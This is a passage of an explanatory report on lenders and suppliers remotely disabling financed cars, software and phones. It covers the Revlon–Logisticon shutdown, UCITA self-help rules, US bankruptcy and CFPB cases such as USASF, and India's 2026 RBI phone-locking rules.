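Software companies were disabling their customers' systems years before the Denver dealer asked about his nephew's car. In 1989 the cosmetics company Revlon hired Logisticon, a small California firm, to write software to control stock in two huge warehouses. On 9 October 1990 Revlon told Logisticon that the software had never worked properly. Revlon said it wanted to cancel the $1.2 million contract and would withhold further payments until Logisticon fixed the bugs. A week later, in the early hours, Logisticon disabled the software.

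Logisticon entered Revlon's computers over a telephone line without warning and disabled its software because of an unpaid bill. Both distribution centres closed for three days and Revlon sent hundreds of workers home, according to the lawsuit described in The Seattle Times' *Revlon Business Halted After Software Repossessed By Phone* (1990). Time's *No Payment, No Lipstick* reported that the bill was $180,000 and that Revlon claimed the warehouses had been unable to ship as much as $60 million in goods. Logisticon's president defended the shutdown by saying that a small company had no other remedies left.

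Revlon and Logisticon settled, so no court decided who was right. Logisticon had a case, because a supplier that must sue a much larger customer may run out of money before it wins. Revlon had one too, because it was withholding payment for a product it thought was defective. Logisticon decided the dispute in its own favour when it switched the software off, and it enforced that decision by causing Revlon a loss hundreds of times larger than the bill.

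A federal court in Minnesota did rule on a shutdown the following year, in American Computer Trust Leasing v. Jack Farrell Implement. A supplier had remotely deactivated a farm-equipment dealer's software after the dealer stopped paying, and the court sided with the supplier because the contract gave it the right to do so.

The High Court also left a lock in place in a dispute between an English car dealership, Blade Motor Group, and its software supplier, Reynolds & Reynolds. The supplier claimed that Blade had broken a 2014 contract by moving to a competitor, and locked it out of the system that held its customer records. Blade disputed the debt and told the court that the lock was doing irreparable harm to its business (Pinsent Masons, 2018).

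### Different rules for installed and hosted software

The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, or UCITA, was an attempt to write standard rules for software contracts. Only Virginia and Maryland adopted it, but it has the most detailed American rules on shutting off software for a breach of contract. In the Code of Virginia's *Limitations on electronic self-help*, a supplier may not disable mass-market software at all. For other software, the procedure has several steps:

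1. The customer must separately agree to a term that allows electronic self-help. Agreeing to the licence as a whole does not count.
2. The customer names a person to receive any notice, and the contract must include a simple way to change that person.
3. The supplier sends that person a notice stating the alleged breach and whom to contact about it.
4. The supplier waits 45 days after the customer receives the notice.

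During the 45 days, the customer can write back with a good-faith description of the damage a shutdown would do. If the shutdown turns out to be wrongful, that letter helps the customer recover consequential losses, even if the contract excludes them. So a supplier that goes ahead after receiving the letter knows roughly how much it might have to pay if it is wrong. The customer can also ask a court for an injunction, and the court must consider the request promptly.

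As in Connecticut, a supplier that has given proper notice still may not carry out a shutdown if it has reason to know that doing so will seriously harm the public. Before a breach, the parties cannot agree to weaken any of these rules. Maryland's version, in Justia's *Maryland Commercial Law Section 22-816*, also requires the supplier to give the customer a chance to fix the breach before cancelling the licence.

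Under these rules, Logisticon would have needed a separately agreed term and would have had to wait more than six weeks. But the rules cover software that the customer possesses, which in 1990 meant programs on Revlon's own computers. The Code of Virginia's *Remedies* gives suppliers more freedom under an "access contract", a contract to use someone else's computer system over a network. The supplier may discontinue access on a material breach or whenever the contract allows, and it may cancel the customer's right of access without notice. The restrictions on electronic self-help, including the ban on shutdowns that would endanger the public, do not apply.

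The difference depends on who owns the computer. A supplier that disables software on a customer's machine interferes with someone else's property, while one that closes an account on its own machine only stops providing a service. Prepaid electricity differs from a locked solar panel in the same way. The customer may lose just as much in either case. If Revlon's warehouses had depended on a program running on Logisticon's computers, they would have closed just as quickly, and Virginia's rules would not have required Logisticon to give Revlon even a day's notice.

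This is the closest precedent for software sold as a service. It also fits an AI agent whose deployer reaches the model over a network, because the model provider can stop the agent by refusing requests on its own servers. UCITA's reach is small, and many software contracts expressly exclude it. Still, its drafters considered both situations and applied nearly all the protections to cases where the supplier enters the customer's system.

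### Paying off or selling the loan

A lender's claim on a car or phone lasts only as long as the debt it secures. Once the customer has made the final payment, any shutoff is a wrongful disablement. The lender may still be able to disable the product, because the shutoff unit stays wired into a car until someone removes it, and a phone stays under the lender's control until the lender releases it. Elijah, the shopkeeper, owed nothing on his solar system when it stopped working, because he had paid cash for it more than a year earlier. A lender can regain the right to disable a product if the customer agrees to use it as collateral again for a new loan, as Fenix's customers did in Uganda.

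When a dealer sells a loan, the loan's new owner normally gets the claim on the car too. The dealer then has no right to disable the car but may still have the login to the device company's website. If the two companies' records don't match, a borrower could pay the new owner and still lose the use of the car because the dealer's software shows a missed payment.

### Bankruptcy

In the United States, filing for bankruptcy immediately triggers the automatic stay, which legally requires creditors to stop trying to collect. The stay protects the borrower's property and gives them time to work out a plan. In Chapter 13, the form of bankruptcy that Hampton and Glenn chose, the borrower keeps the property and pays creditors over several years through a trustee. A creditor that wants to act against the property in the meantime must ask the bankruptcy court for permission.

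Hampton filed for bankruptcy on 8 October 2002, and her lawyer's office told the dealer two days later. On 12 October her car would not start. She kept up her payments to the trustee for the next two years. During that time, codes that should have lasted a month usually ran out after two or three weeks, and she could not get new ones at night or at weekends. When she or her lawyer's office called, staff said that she was behind on her payments and did not deserve the car.

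In *Hampton v. Yam's Choice Plus Autos* (2005), the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas held that the dealer had wilfully violated the stay. The dealer argued that any wrong codes were accidents, and that the device, a PayTeck, could not be triggered remotely. The court replied that it did not matter whether the wrong codes were accidental. Hampton was entitled to use her car without having to ask, so the dealer should have made sure she always had a working code, for instance by posting her one each month. Having a PayTeck in the car was not in itself a violation.

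The court awarded her $2,752.86: $26 in lost pay, $1,300 for lifts from friends and relatives, $121.15 for a tow and $1,305.71 for a mobile phone she got in case the car stranded her again. It also awarded legal fees but no punitive damages, because the dealer had 21 other customers in bankruptcy who had the device and knew of none who had had trouble with it. The following year, in *Dawson v. J & B Detail* (2006), the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Ohio awarded $500 plus costs to a woman whose 1996 Mustang had a similar payment-code device.

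A Supreme Court decision has since weakened part of Hampton's reasoning. The Arkansas court compared the dealer to a lender that has repossessed a car. Courts in its region required such lenders to return the car once the owner filed for bankruptcy. In City of Chicago v. Fulton (2021), the Supreme Court held that merely keeping a car seized before the bankruptcy does not violate the part of the stay that protects the borrower's property, because that part forbids acts that change how things stood when the borrower filed.

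Under that test, a lender that sends a disable command after the filing still breaks the rule. A lender that disabled the car beforehand and leaves it off has a better defence, and the borrower may need a separate court order to get it working. A timer falls between these two cases. Hampton's car was running when she filed and stopped four days later, so its condition did change after the filing, but the dealer had sent no command and had only failed to supply a working code.

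Glenn's case was easier because Ed's sent the command after he had filed for bankruptcy. It is unclear from the record whether Ed's sent it just before or just after Glenn told its sales manager about the bankruptcy on the phone. Either way, the manager knew by the end of the call and kept the car disabled for two more days, even after Glenn's lawyer faxed confirmation. Glenn paid $499 for a rental car to get to a medical appointment and drive his grandchildren.

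Ed's argued in its defence that it owned the car, but the court answered that Glenn's right to use a leased car was itself protected property. Ed's also said the car was uninsured, which was untrue and would have made no difference. Finally, it argued that a customer's word on a Sunday morning was not enough, because many people falsely claim to have filed for bankruptcy. The court held that spoken notice was enough. It noted that believing a false claim would have let a customer drive for a short time without paying, whereas disbelieving Glenn's true claim broke federal law and left him without a car.

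The court awarded $4,179 for the rental car and legal fees, plus $25,000 in punitive damages. The manager, who had worked at the company for 28 years, testified that, to her knowledge, bankruptcy had never applied to one of its cars. The court took this as evidence of a long-standing practice rather than a single error.

### When the lender or the device company fails

A lender's bankruptcy does not cancel its customers' debts. The loans are assets, and a trustee or buyer can keep collecting them and enforcing the claim on the product. But there may no longer be anyone to answer the phone and give out the codes.

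When a lender closes, the effect on customers depends on how the switch works. A car that stops only on command keeps running, although one that is already disabled stays that way. A product that needs regular permission stops when the permission runs out. Hampton's dealer kept its customers' codes in a notebook at its office. If the dealer had closed and the notebook had gone missing, every customer's car would have stopped within weeks, even if the customer had paid on time. Solar customers with keypad units run the same risk.

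Section 9-609 does not require a lender to leave the codes with anyone else. If a lender went out of business, support staff at the device company PassTime could presumably go on granting 24-hour overrides, but not if PassTime also failed.

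## Wrongful shutdowns, misuse and complaints

Oscar Fabela's creditor disabled his car by mistake. Ed's Used Car Rental disabled Roy Glenn's on purpose and broke bankruptcy law by doing so. Complaints about remote switches mix cases as different as these, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Most of them fall into four groups:

- A stop without grounds: the lender disables the product although the borrower is not in default, or after agreeing not to.
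- A permitted stop that does too much harm: the borrower is late and the contract allows the shutdown, but it puts someone in danger or costs far more than the debt.
- A stop by someone unauthorised: a person with no right to use the switch gets hold of it.
- Use for another purpose: the lender uses the switch, or the tracking that comes with it, for something other than collecting the debt it secures.

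### How USASF disabled the wrong cars

The best-documented unjustified shutdowns were carried out by the loan servicer USASF. Its policy was four days of warning tones and a shutdown on the fifth, unless the borrower had promised to pay. According to the CFPB's complaint, USASF broke this policy tens of thousands of times from 2016 onwards.

USASF wrongly disabled cars at least 7,500 times. In at least 5,200 of these cases, the borrower was not in default or had promised to pay. In at least 1,500 others, USASF had explicitly told the borrower it would not disable the car. The complaint doesn't explain the remaining 800 or so. USASF also sounded warning tones more than 71,000 times at borrowers who had paid or were not in default. Many of them heard the beeps for four days, and in hundreds of cases for longer.

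USASF blamed programming errors, poor communication between systems and human error. That explanation is vague, but the complaint shows how easily such errors could happen. A borrower who promised to pay was protected only if USASF updated the account and passed the change on. The billing records were also unreliable. USASF charged borrowers twice for insurance at least 34,000 times, at a cost of around $100 a month. Until 2019 USASF often took more than 60 days to correct a double charge, and after it changed software suppliers the average rose to over 120 days.

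Some borrowers fell behind because of the extra charge and had their cars repossessed. The complaint doesn't specify how many of the 7,500 disablements started with a billing error. But if a company disables cars after five days and takes four months to correct a bill, it will probably disable some cars whose owners owe nothing.

USASF made far fewer mistakes with repossession than with disablement. It admitted to 78 wrongful repossessions, and the CFPB counted at least four more, of cars belonging to active-duty service members. That is about one for every ninety wrongful disablements. Much of the difference must come from USASF disabling cars more often than it repossessed them, since disablement came weeks before repossession.

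Repossession also took longer and involved more people, although they did not always catch mistakes. At least 47 borrowers lost their cars after making a payment that should have stopped the repossession. Until December 2021, USASF had no automatic way to tell the company directing its repossession agents when to cancel one.

### The price of a false warning

The CFPB asked the court for $500 for each wrongful disablement, $100 for each day of false warnings and $5,000 for each wrongful repossession. In August 2024 Judge Victoria Calvert, of the federal district court in Atlanta, found USASF liable but refused to award damages on those figures. The agency's lawyers had based the flat amounts on statements from harmed borrowers and awards in similar cases, and its data scientist had used them to calculate the totals.

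Calvert wrote in the CFPB case that the court was "not comfortable extrapolating from the anecdotal evidence". The borrowers who gave statements might have suffered more than most. She asked for expert evidence that the amounts reflected what USASF's borrowers generally went through.

The agency came back with the same three amounts and an expert, Christopher Kulka, who had spent 15 years studying the auto finance market. Kulka called each amount "conservative and reasonable", based on knowledge of the industry, academic research and the borrowers' statements. Calvert accepted this in November 2024, and the final order in the CFPB case awarded the following compensatory damages:

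| Harm | Flat amount | Damages | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False warnings | $100 a day | $21,250,300 | 83.3% |
| Wrongful disablements | $500 each | $3,760,266 | 14.7% |
| Wrongful repossessions | $5,000 each | $508,800 | 2.0% |
| Total | | $25,519,366 | 100% |

False warnings account for about 83% of the damages, even though a car still runs while it beeps. At $100 a day, the $21,250,300 in damages for them covers about 212,500 days of beeping, or roughly three days for each of the 71,000 false warnings. That is about $300 per false warning, more than half the average for a disablement, and there were more than nine times as many false warnings as disablements.

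The figure of $100 a day for a noise is easier to understand given the harms that the CFPB's examiners had described in 2022. A borrower who hears the tones may stop using the car for fear that the lender is about to disable it, and anyone nearby can hear that the driver is supposedly behind on payments.

The two amounts are hard to compare, though, because the warnings are valued per day, while each disablement is valued at $500 whether the car was off for an hour or a week. The total also depends heavily on the daily rate. Cutting that rate to $50 would lower the total by $10.6 million, while doubling the amount for a disablement would add less than $3.8 million. Nobody argued for a different figure, because USASF never responded to the lawsuit.

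### What USASF's borrowers received

USASF's affiliated dealer wound down most of its businesses in April 2023. The CFPB sued USASF on 2 August, and USASF filed for bankruptcy on 25 August. The case ended in a default judgment, which a court can enter when a defendant does not respond. The court took the CFPB's factual allegations as admitted, so no trial tested them. The main error counts are still fairly reliable because USASF had admitted them to the agency before the lawsuit, but only the agency's own evidence supports the dollar amounts.

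The automatic stay, which had protected Hampton and Glenn from their creditors, also protects a bankrupt lender. It has an exception for government agencies enforcing the law, so the court could enter a judgment, but the CFPB could not simply collect the money. The CFPB's case summary, *USASF Servicing, LLC*, lists an award of $32,627,689 for consumers and a $10 million penalty. The consumers' share includes the $25.5 million in damages, $5.8 million in unrefunded insurance premiums and $1.3 million in interest.

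The money for USASF's borrowers will come mainly from other companies' penalties. The CFPB's *Civil Penalty Fund* explains that the agency pools the penalties it collects and can use them to pay victims when the wrongdoer cannot. On 30 May 2025 the agency set aside the full $32,627,689 for USASF's borrowers. The CFPB's *Civil Penalty Fund and Bureau-Administered Redress Annual Report* (2026) does not list USASF among the companies that paid penalties in the year to September 2025.

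The agency had sent out none of the money by the end of September 2025. It expected to start within the next year, but it is unclear whether it did. A borrower whose car USASF wrongly disabled in 2016 could have waited ten years for $500. Some borrowers may never collect their share. In the six payment programmes that finished in the year to September 2025, people claimed between 46% and 99% of the money sent to them.

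### Examiners' findings and enforcement in 2026

The CFPB had reported the same kind of error before it sued. Its examiners can inspect a company's records without publicly naming the company. *Supervisory Highlights, Issue 28, Fall 2022* summarised examinations completed in the first half of that year. Examiners found that faults in servicers' internal systems had activated devices in the cars of borrowers who were not past due. Some of the cars would not start and others beeped, often for several days. The servicers proposed changes to prevent further errors.

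The findings don't show how widespread the problem was, because they give no counts and the agency writes "servicers" even when a finding concerns only one company. The same issue describes unrefunded add-on products and double-billed insurance, which also appear in the USASF lawsuit. The examiners may have been describing USASF, so the findings can't count as independent evidence of errors at other companies.

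Federal enforcement has since weakened. Americans for Financial Reform's *CFPB Dropped Enforcement Actions July 2026 Update* (2026), a count by an advocacy group, found that the CFPB had permanently dismissed 23 public cases that were pending when President Trump took office. The agency had also cancelled or changed at least 23 settlements, in some cases reducing penalties or calling off payments to consumers. USASF's borrowers have done better so far, because the agency set aside money for them after the change of administration.

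Some states are doing more. In a case that does not involve disablement, thirteen state attorneys general sued a New York lender in March 2026 over what they called hundreds of millions of dollars in hidden fees and interest, according to the law firm Goodwin's *State Attorneys General Sue Lender for Alleged “Bait-and-Switch” Scheme* (2026). Goodwin's review of 2025 describes a new New York law that lets the state's attorney general sue corporations over unfair practices. The CFPB's case against USASF rested on a similar federal ban, so New York may now be able to bring such a case itself.

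### A sick child and a late payment

Mary Bolender's daughter was having an asthma attack and needed to go to hospital, but the car would not start because the lender had disabled it over a missed payment. Jalopnik's *Auto Lenders Are Risking People's Lives With Remote Shut Down Devices* retells her story from the New York Times and adds that the lender had shut off the car four times that year. PYMNTS appears to describe the same case, without naming the mother, and reports that the payment was three days late.

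The lender may not have been entitled to do this. Consumer lawyers told the Times that such shutdowns break laws that require at least 30 days of missed payments before a repossession, and Bolender had never been that late. If they were right, the lender had no grounds. If a contract like Glenn's governed the loan, the shutdown was probably permitted, but it was still wrong because of the harm it did. Bolender needed a way to restart the car within minutes. Better payment records would not have prevented the harm, because she really was late and the lender could not have known that her child would fall ill.

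Tom Hudson, a car-finance lawyer, responds to this kind of case in Auto Dealer Today's *Better Than Repossession* (2015). He argues that if the lender had towed the car instead, the mother of a sick child probably couldn't get it back until the next day, whereas with a starter-interrupt device she only has to make a phone call. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Late Payment?* (2018), the marketing director of the device maker PassTime makes the related argument that the device gives the borrower and the lender time to agree on a payment plan.

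A disabled car is easier to get back than a towed one, as Hudson says. But a lender that can only repossess will rarely do so after three days, so Bolender would probably have had a working car without the device. The phone call may also fail to get the car running. Some borrowers told the Times that their emergency codes often failed or could be used only once. Hampton's dealer gave out no codes at night, when an emergency is hardest to deal with.

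Hudson also assumes that the borrower is in default and presumably knows it. There was little public evidence against this assumption when he wrote in 2015, but USASF's thousands of errors show that a lender can be wrong about the default. A borrower who has paid has no reason to expect a shutdown.

### Can the device stop a moving car?

In 2012 T. Candice Smith was on her way to work in the express lane of a Las Vegas freeway when the steering wheel froze and the car shut off. Weil's *Auto Controllers* describes how Smith and a friend pushed the car to the side of the road, where she noticed the lender's device chirping inside the dashboard. When she phoned the lender, he insisted that the device could only stop a car from starting and refused to accept responsibility.

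The lender disabled Smith's car at least four more times, once while she was driving, and then took her to court for missed payments. Later investigations showed that the lender had received the payments but failed to credit them to her account. She had never been more than a couple of days late.

She told her story to a Nevada legislative committee the following year, and the national press reported it. Hudson objected that regulators were treating one borrower's unproven allegation as fact. He wrote that nobody had verified any case of a creditor using the device to stop a moving vehicle. The device interrupts the starter, which a running engine does not need. Other borrowers told the Times that their cars had shut down while idling at traffic lights, but nobody seems to have verified those accounts either.

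Smith and the industry could both be right. Weil points out that an engine can stall for reasons unrelated to the device, particularly in the cheap used cars these dealers sell, and that the driver cannot restart it if the device has cut off the starter. A faulty or badly installed unit could also cause a stall. Early versions had a voltage monitor to ensure the car was not moving before the unit acted, which someone evidently thought was necessary, but the monitor could fail.

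If Smith's engine stalled by itself, the lender was right that the device had not stopped it. But the device would still have left her stuck on a freeway by keeping her from restarting the engine.

Hudson adds that creditors usually disable cars in the early hours, when the borrower is likely to be asleep. This is a sensible precaution, but a car parked underground at 3 a.m. might not receive the command until its owner has driven out in the morning. Records of when the lender sent the command and when the unit carried it out would help explain what happened to a driver like Smith, but only the companies keep those records.

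Weil reports that a 2017 Nevada law bans lenders from disabling a vehicle while it is operating or when its owner is less than thirty days overdue. The law also requires lenders to certify that the device is properly installed and to provide emergency restarts. It did not settle the argument over whether the devices can stop a running car. If they cannot, the ban on disabling an operating vehicle does not restrict lenders.

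### One password and 1,100 cars

In early 2010, customers of the Texas Auto Center dealership in Austin began calling to report that their cars would not start or that their horns were honking continuously. Some had to disconnect the battery to silence the horn. The dealership at first suspected mechanical problems.

Police concluded that a 20-year-old former dealership employee had disabled cars and set off horns over the internet. In *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet*, Carlton (2010) reported for the Associated Press that he was accused of using a former colleague's password to attack more than 100 cars. Owners were stranded at home or at work, paid for tow trucks and lost wages. Someone had also falsely listed the dead rapper Tupac Shakur in the dealership's records as the buyer of a 2009 vehicle, and had ordered $130,000 in parts and equipment from the device maker.

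The dealership had closed the man's own account when it let him go. According to a news report quoted in *Disabling Cars by Remote Control*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, the intruder first searched for particular customers by name, then found a list of all 1,100 customers with the device and started working through it alphabetically. The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010) reported that the problem ended only when the dealership reset its passwords.

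Police arrested the former employee on 17 March and charged him with felony breach of computer security. These reports cover the arrest but not whether he was convicted. A manager at the dealership thought the former employee had meant it as a harmless prank.

Rules about default and notice could not have helped these customers, because the intruder was not enforcing a loan. The system evidently accepted commands from anyone with a working password, whether or not the customer had missed a payment, and one login could reach every car the dealership had fitted with the device. Requiring a second person to approve large batches of shutdowns would have made the attack harder. So would automatically checking each command against the customer's account, although the intruder could apparently change the records too.

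Attackers may be able to disable a car without a stolen password. *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems*, a study from the University of California San Diego, reports critical weaknesses in three of the six Bluetooth-controlled systems it examined, including two that dealers install. A malicious phone app could unlock, start or immobilise the car. UC San Diego's *2 million cars with anti theft systems installed by dealers* puts the number of vulnerable vehicles at 2.2 million or more. These are anti-theft systems, so the study does not show that lenders' devices have the same weaknesses. But any car with a remote immobiliser is a potential target, even if its owner has no debt.

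### Following the borrower

Many starter-interrupt devices also report the car's location, so a lender can learn things that have little to do with the loan. Jalopnik retells the case of a woman who left her abusive husband and went to a shelter. The shelter was outside the four counties where her loan agreement required her to keep the car. The device alerted the lender, which sent a tow truck. A consumer lawyer in Austin said the woman was terrified that her husband could learn her location from the towing company.

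She had agreed to the four-county limit, and a lender can reasonably worry about a car that leaves the area for good. But the alert showed only that the car had crossed the boundary. If the lender had called her before sending the truck, it might have learned that she was in hiding.

Some lenders use tracking to predict who will miss a payment. Jalopnik describes software from the device company Spireon that can alert a lender when a borrower stops driving to work, since someone who has lost a job may soon stop paying. It also reports that some lenders have disabled cars because of unusual GPS activity. A borrower who changes jobs or goes on holiday could lose the use of the car without missing a payment.

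Regulators have treated tracking mainly as a privacy matter. Weil writes that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, began investigating several finance companies' use of the devices in 2017. A Nevada law from the same year requires lenders to delete location data after 180 days. Weil thinks such rules are needed but don't go far enough, because they don't address the unaffordable lending that Atta-Krah also criticises.

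A lender can also misuse the switch without tracking anyone. Elijah's supplier used the lock on his fully paid solar system to collect payment for a health insurance policy, and the lock worked as well as it would have for a missed solar payment.

### Why complaints cannot give an error rate

The USASF case gives the number of wrongful disablements but not the total number of disablements, so the error rate can't be calculated. It would be one in ten if USASF disabled cars 75,000 times in those years, and one in a hundred if it did so 750,000 times.

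According to the complaint, about 64,000 people bought an add-on insurance product from USASF's affiliated dealer between February 2017 and August 2021, so USASF had at least that many customers. If the count of 7,500 is complete, there were at most about 12 wrongful disablements for every 100 customers. This is not an error rate, because one customer may have suffered several of them, as Smith did with her lender. The national figure of about two million vehicles with devices by 2014, which KCUR took from the New York Times, also doesn't show how often lenders used them.

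Counting complaints would not reliably show how often shutdowns are wrongful. Some complaints come from borrowers who were in default and had received proper warning. Other borrowers never complain, perhaps because they think the car has broken down, as the Austin dealership did at first. Cases that reach the newspapers are even less typical. Weil calls Smith's experience somewhat unusual because she could make most of her payments on time and nearly died, while most borrowers with these devices have less dramatic stories.

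Some shutdown stories are also unfounded. In July 2026 a viral video claimed that a Ford Bronco had been remotely disabled over a late payment. Ford denied the claim, and WBAP's *Viral Ford Bronco Shutdown Claim Raises Questions About Remote Vehicle Controls* (2026) found no evidence for it.

The CFPB received more than 6.5 million complaints in 2025. In August 2026 it stopped publishing consumers' written accounts of their complaints, arguing that the accounts are one-sided and unrepresentative and that it has no practical way to verify each one. In the National Consumer Law Center's statement *Trump Administration Removes Consumer Reports from Public Database*, consumer groups object that hiding the details lets problems grow.

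These accounts can show that a problem exists and give an investigator a lead, though the CFPB is right that they can't show how common the problem is. The agency still collects complaints and has moved the old accounts to an online reading room, but outsiders can no longer read new ones as they come in.

A lender could calculate the error rate from its own records by comparing each disable command with the borrower's payments and promises on that day. USASF had enough information to admit to 7,500 wrongful disablements once a regulator was investigating. An individual borrower cannot calculate the rate because they see only what happens to their own car.

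## India's halt to phone locking and the rules that replaced it

American regulators mostly dealt with remote disablement after it had gone wrong. By contrast, India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), asked lenders in 2024 to stop locking the phones of borrowers in default, according to a September 2025 Reuters report, *RBI plans to give lenders key power to recover small loans*. The RBI later wrote detailed rules that allow locking again from 1 January 2027.

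The American notice laws mainly control when a lender may act. India's rules also limit how much of a phone the lender can switch off, set a deadline for turning it back on, and require the lender to pay the borrower a fixed amount for each hour it is late. These rules could affect many people, because Indians buy over a third of consumer electronics, including phones, with small loans, according to a 2024 study by the lender Home Credit Finance cited by Reuters.

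### From the halt to new rules

Before the halt, Indian lenders worked with phone makers to disable phones through a built-in app, which gave them some security for otherwise unsecured loans. Storyboard18's *RBI device-blocking clampdown triggers 20% monthly rise in smartphone loan defaults* (2025) reports that the RBI was concerned that lenders were sharing data about customers' defaults with manufacturers, and that a lock disabled what was often a customer's main digital device.

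News reports call the halt a request, advice or a directive, so it is hard to tell how binding it was. By September 2025 the RBI was planning to reverse it. Caalley's *RBI may give lenders key power to lock your phones* (2025), which summarises the Reuters report, mentions two conditions: the borrower's prior consent and protection of their data. On 1 October the RBI's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, confirmed that it was studying the idea. His deputy, Rajeshwar Rao, said the RBI had to balance customers' rights and privacy against creditors' needs (Varier, *RBI examining digital phone locking as loan recovery tool, says governor*).

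The rules began as part of a wider reform of debt collection, which followed complaints about abusive and harassing collectors. The RBI published a first draft on 12 February 2026. In a May press release, the RBI (2026) said respondents had asked it to let lenders restrict financed phones. It added a provision allowing this to a revised draft on 20 May and gave the public eleven days to comment.

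On 6 August the RBI (2026) issued final directions for nine types of lender, along with a statement on the feedback it received. The *Reserve Bank of India (Commercial Banks – Responsible Business Conduct) Fourth Amendment Directions* (2026) cover commercial banks. The RBI's *Non-Banking Financial Companies* directions (2026) contain the same clauses on phones.

### Did defaults rise after the halt?

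The best-known figure comes from Ananth Shroff, founder of the debt-collection startup DPDzero, who claimed that delinquencies on phone loans had risen 20% month on month since the RBI restricted locking in late 2024. Storyboard18 reported the claim, citing the Economic Times.

Growth of 20% a month for eleven months would multiply delinquencies more than sevenfold. Storyboard18 doesn't report the starting level or the number of months, so the figure may describe only a short period. Shroff's company also makes its money from overdue loans.

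Even if defaults rose sharply, the missing lock may not be the only reason. Some lenders cut back on phone loans after the halt and favoured customers with better credit records. When a lender makes fewer new loans, old ones that have gone bad become a larger share of the total. The lock may also have helped to hide that some borrowers could not afford their loans from the start.

Outstanding loans for consumer durables, the category that includes phones, fell about 4% in the year to September 2025, from 232.6 billion rupees to 222.8 billion. By industry estimates, phones make up as much as half of this lending, so the total can't show how far phone loans fell.

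The randomised trial in Uganda makes some rise in Indian defaults believable, but Shroff's figure can't show how large the rise was.

### Which phones a lender may restrict

Under the final rules, a lender may restrict a phone, tablet or laptop only to recover the loan that paid for it. It cannot lock a phone because the owner has fallen behind on a car loan or mortgage. It also cannot use a fully paid phone as security for a later cash loan, as Fenix did with solar units in Uganda. CGAP thought that practice could look like ransomware.

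The loan agreement must permit the restrictions "expressly and unambiguously" and set out the procedure. The lender must then give notice describing the restrictions before imposing them. The RBI's May draft, *Draft Reserve Bank of India (Commercial Banks – Responsible Business Conduct) Amendment Directions* (2026), fixed the notice periods. The lender would have sent one notice when the loan was 60 days past due, giving the borrower at least 21 days to pay, and then a second giving at least 7 more days. The final rules let the lender set these periods in the loan agreement.

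The draft also barred lenders from passing a disputed debt to their collectors until they had dealt with the borrower's complaint. The final rules drop this protection, though it is unclear whether it would have stopped an automatic lock. The lenders' association had argued that borrowers would file repeated complaints to avoid collectors. That could well happen, but a borrower who has paid on time, as Oscar Fabela had, now has no guaranteed pause while the lender checks its records.

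### Thirty days, then sixty

A lender may not restrict a phone until the loan is 30 days past due. It can then remove functions gradually, but before day 60 it may not block outgoing calls or apply the full set of restrictions in the contract. Safaricom in Kenya limited phones on day four and blocked outgoing calls and texts on day seven.

The May draft would have made lenders wait 90 days before restricting a phone in any way. The Finance Industry Development Council (FIDC), an association of non-bank lenders, asked for 30 days instead in its *Submission on Draft Reserve Bank of India … Amendment Directions* (2026), a letter dated 30 May. The letter described a typical loan of ₹25,000, repaid at about ₹2,500 a month over roughly nine months. FIDC argued that with loans this short, a long wait gives borrowers time to sell the phone.

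Suppose a borrower with such a loan misses the payment due on 1 March 2027 and pays nothing afterwards. Under the draft, the lender could not have acted until 30 May, by which time the borrower would have missed three payments totalling ₹7,500. Under the final rules, the lender can begin on 31 March, when only one payment of ₹2,500 is overdue, and the borrower could lose outgoing calls from 30 April.

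FIDC's argument is strong for a nine-month loan, since 90 days is a third of its length, but weaker for a borrower who has lost a job and needs more than a month to find another. FIDC thought payments of this size were not usually a significant burden, but they can be for a borrower with no income. The final rules partly address this by requiring every lender to have a plan for borrowers in financial distress, including documented contact before the lender escalates the case.

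The shorter wait was not the only change between May and August:

| | Draft, May 2026 | Final rules, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First restriction | 90 days past due | 30 days past due |
| Full restrictions | No separate date | 60 days past due |
| Outgoing calls | No specific protection | Protected until day 60 |
| Functions listed as essential | Internet, incoming calls, emergency SOS, public-safety alerts | Incoming calls, SMS, emergency SOS |
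| Use for work | No specific protection | Lender must not prevent it |
| Late or wrongful lock | ₹250 an hour, no cap | ₹250 an hour, capped at the loan amount |

### What must keep working

The final rules require lenders to restrict a phone gradually, not disable it all at once. Incoming calls, text messages and emergency SOS must always work, so someone with a restricted phone can still hear from a child's school or receive a bank's one-time password.

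The loss of guaranteed internet access is the most surprising change, because the lenders had not asked for it. FIDC wanted to start at 30 days "without impacting incoming calls and internet access". The RBI allowed the earlier start but removed internet access from the list of protected functions.

Without the internet, a borrower cannot use WhatsApp or make an ordinary smartphone payment through UPI, India's instant payment system. That could include the payment that would unlock the phone, unless the lender leaves its own payment app working. The borrower might also lose the internet a month before losing outgoing calls, even if they make most of their calls over it. But the rules introduce the protected functions with "such as", so the list is not complete, and a borrower could argue that the internet is essential too.

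Under a new protection, restrictions must not stop borrowers from doing work-related activities. This may restore much of what the list leaves out. *When the Recovery Call Comes* (2026), a guide for lenders by the law firm Corporate Professionals, gives the examples of a driver or delivery worker who finds jobs through an app. Such a worker needs the internet, maps, outgoing calls and probably the camera, so a lender could restrict very little.

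This protection addresses CGAP's doubt about locking products that people use to earn a living, but it would be difficult to apply. A teacher may use WhatsApp to reach parents, and a market trader may take payments on the same phone their children use for games. The lender is not allowed to inspect the phone's personal data to find out whether the borrower uses it for work. It could ask about the borrower's job when making the loan, but the answer may be out of date by the time the borrower defaults. A borrower who has lost a job might need the phone to look for another, and the rules do not make clear whether a job search counts as work.

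In Gertler and colleagues' model of Mexican phone loans, a grace period worked better than locking only some functions. If India is similar, the 30-day wait should help borrowers, while keeping the protected functions unlocked should make credit somewhat more expensive. But the model did not include emergencies or lost earnings, which are the best reasons for protecting calls and work.

Borrowers must also be able to check at any time which restrictions apply to their phone. This would help them tell whether the lender has locked the phone or it is broken.

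### Existing locks that may not comply

Some of the locks described earlier would probably break these rules. For example, an Indian lender covered by them could not use M-KOPA's pay-as-you-go lock, because it took effect as soon as the paid time ran out and blocked ordinary incoming calls and texts.

Samsung's offline lock raises a similar problem. If a lender in India used it and it locked the phone of a borrower who was up to date on payments but had been out of coverage, that would seem to be a wrongful restriction. The rules apply to the lender whether it runs the lock itself or uses another company's, even if the lender argues that it could not switch the feature off because Samsung had made it compulsory for device-financing businesses.

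### Data and release

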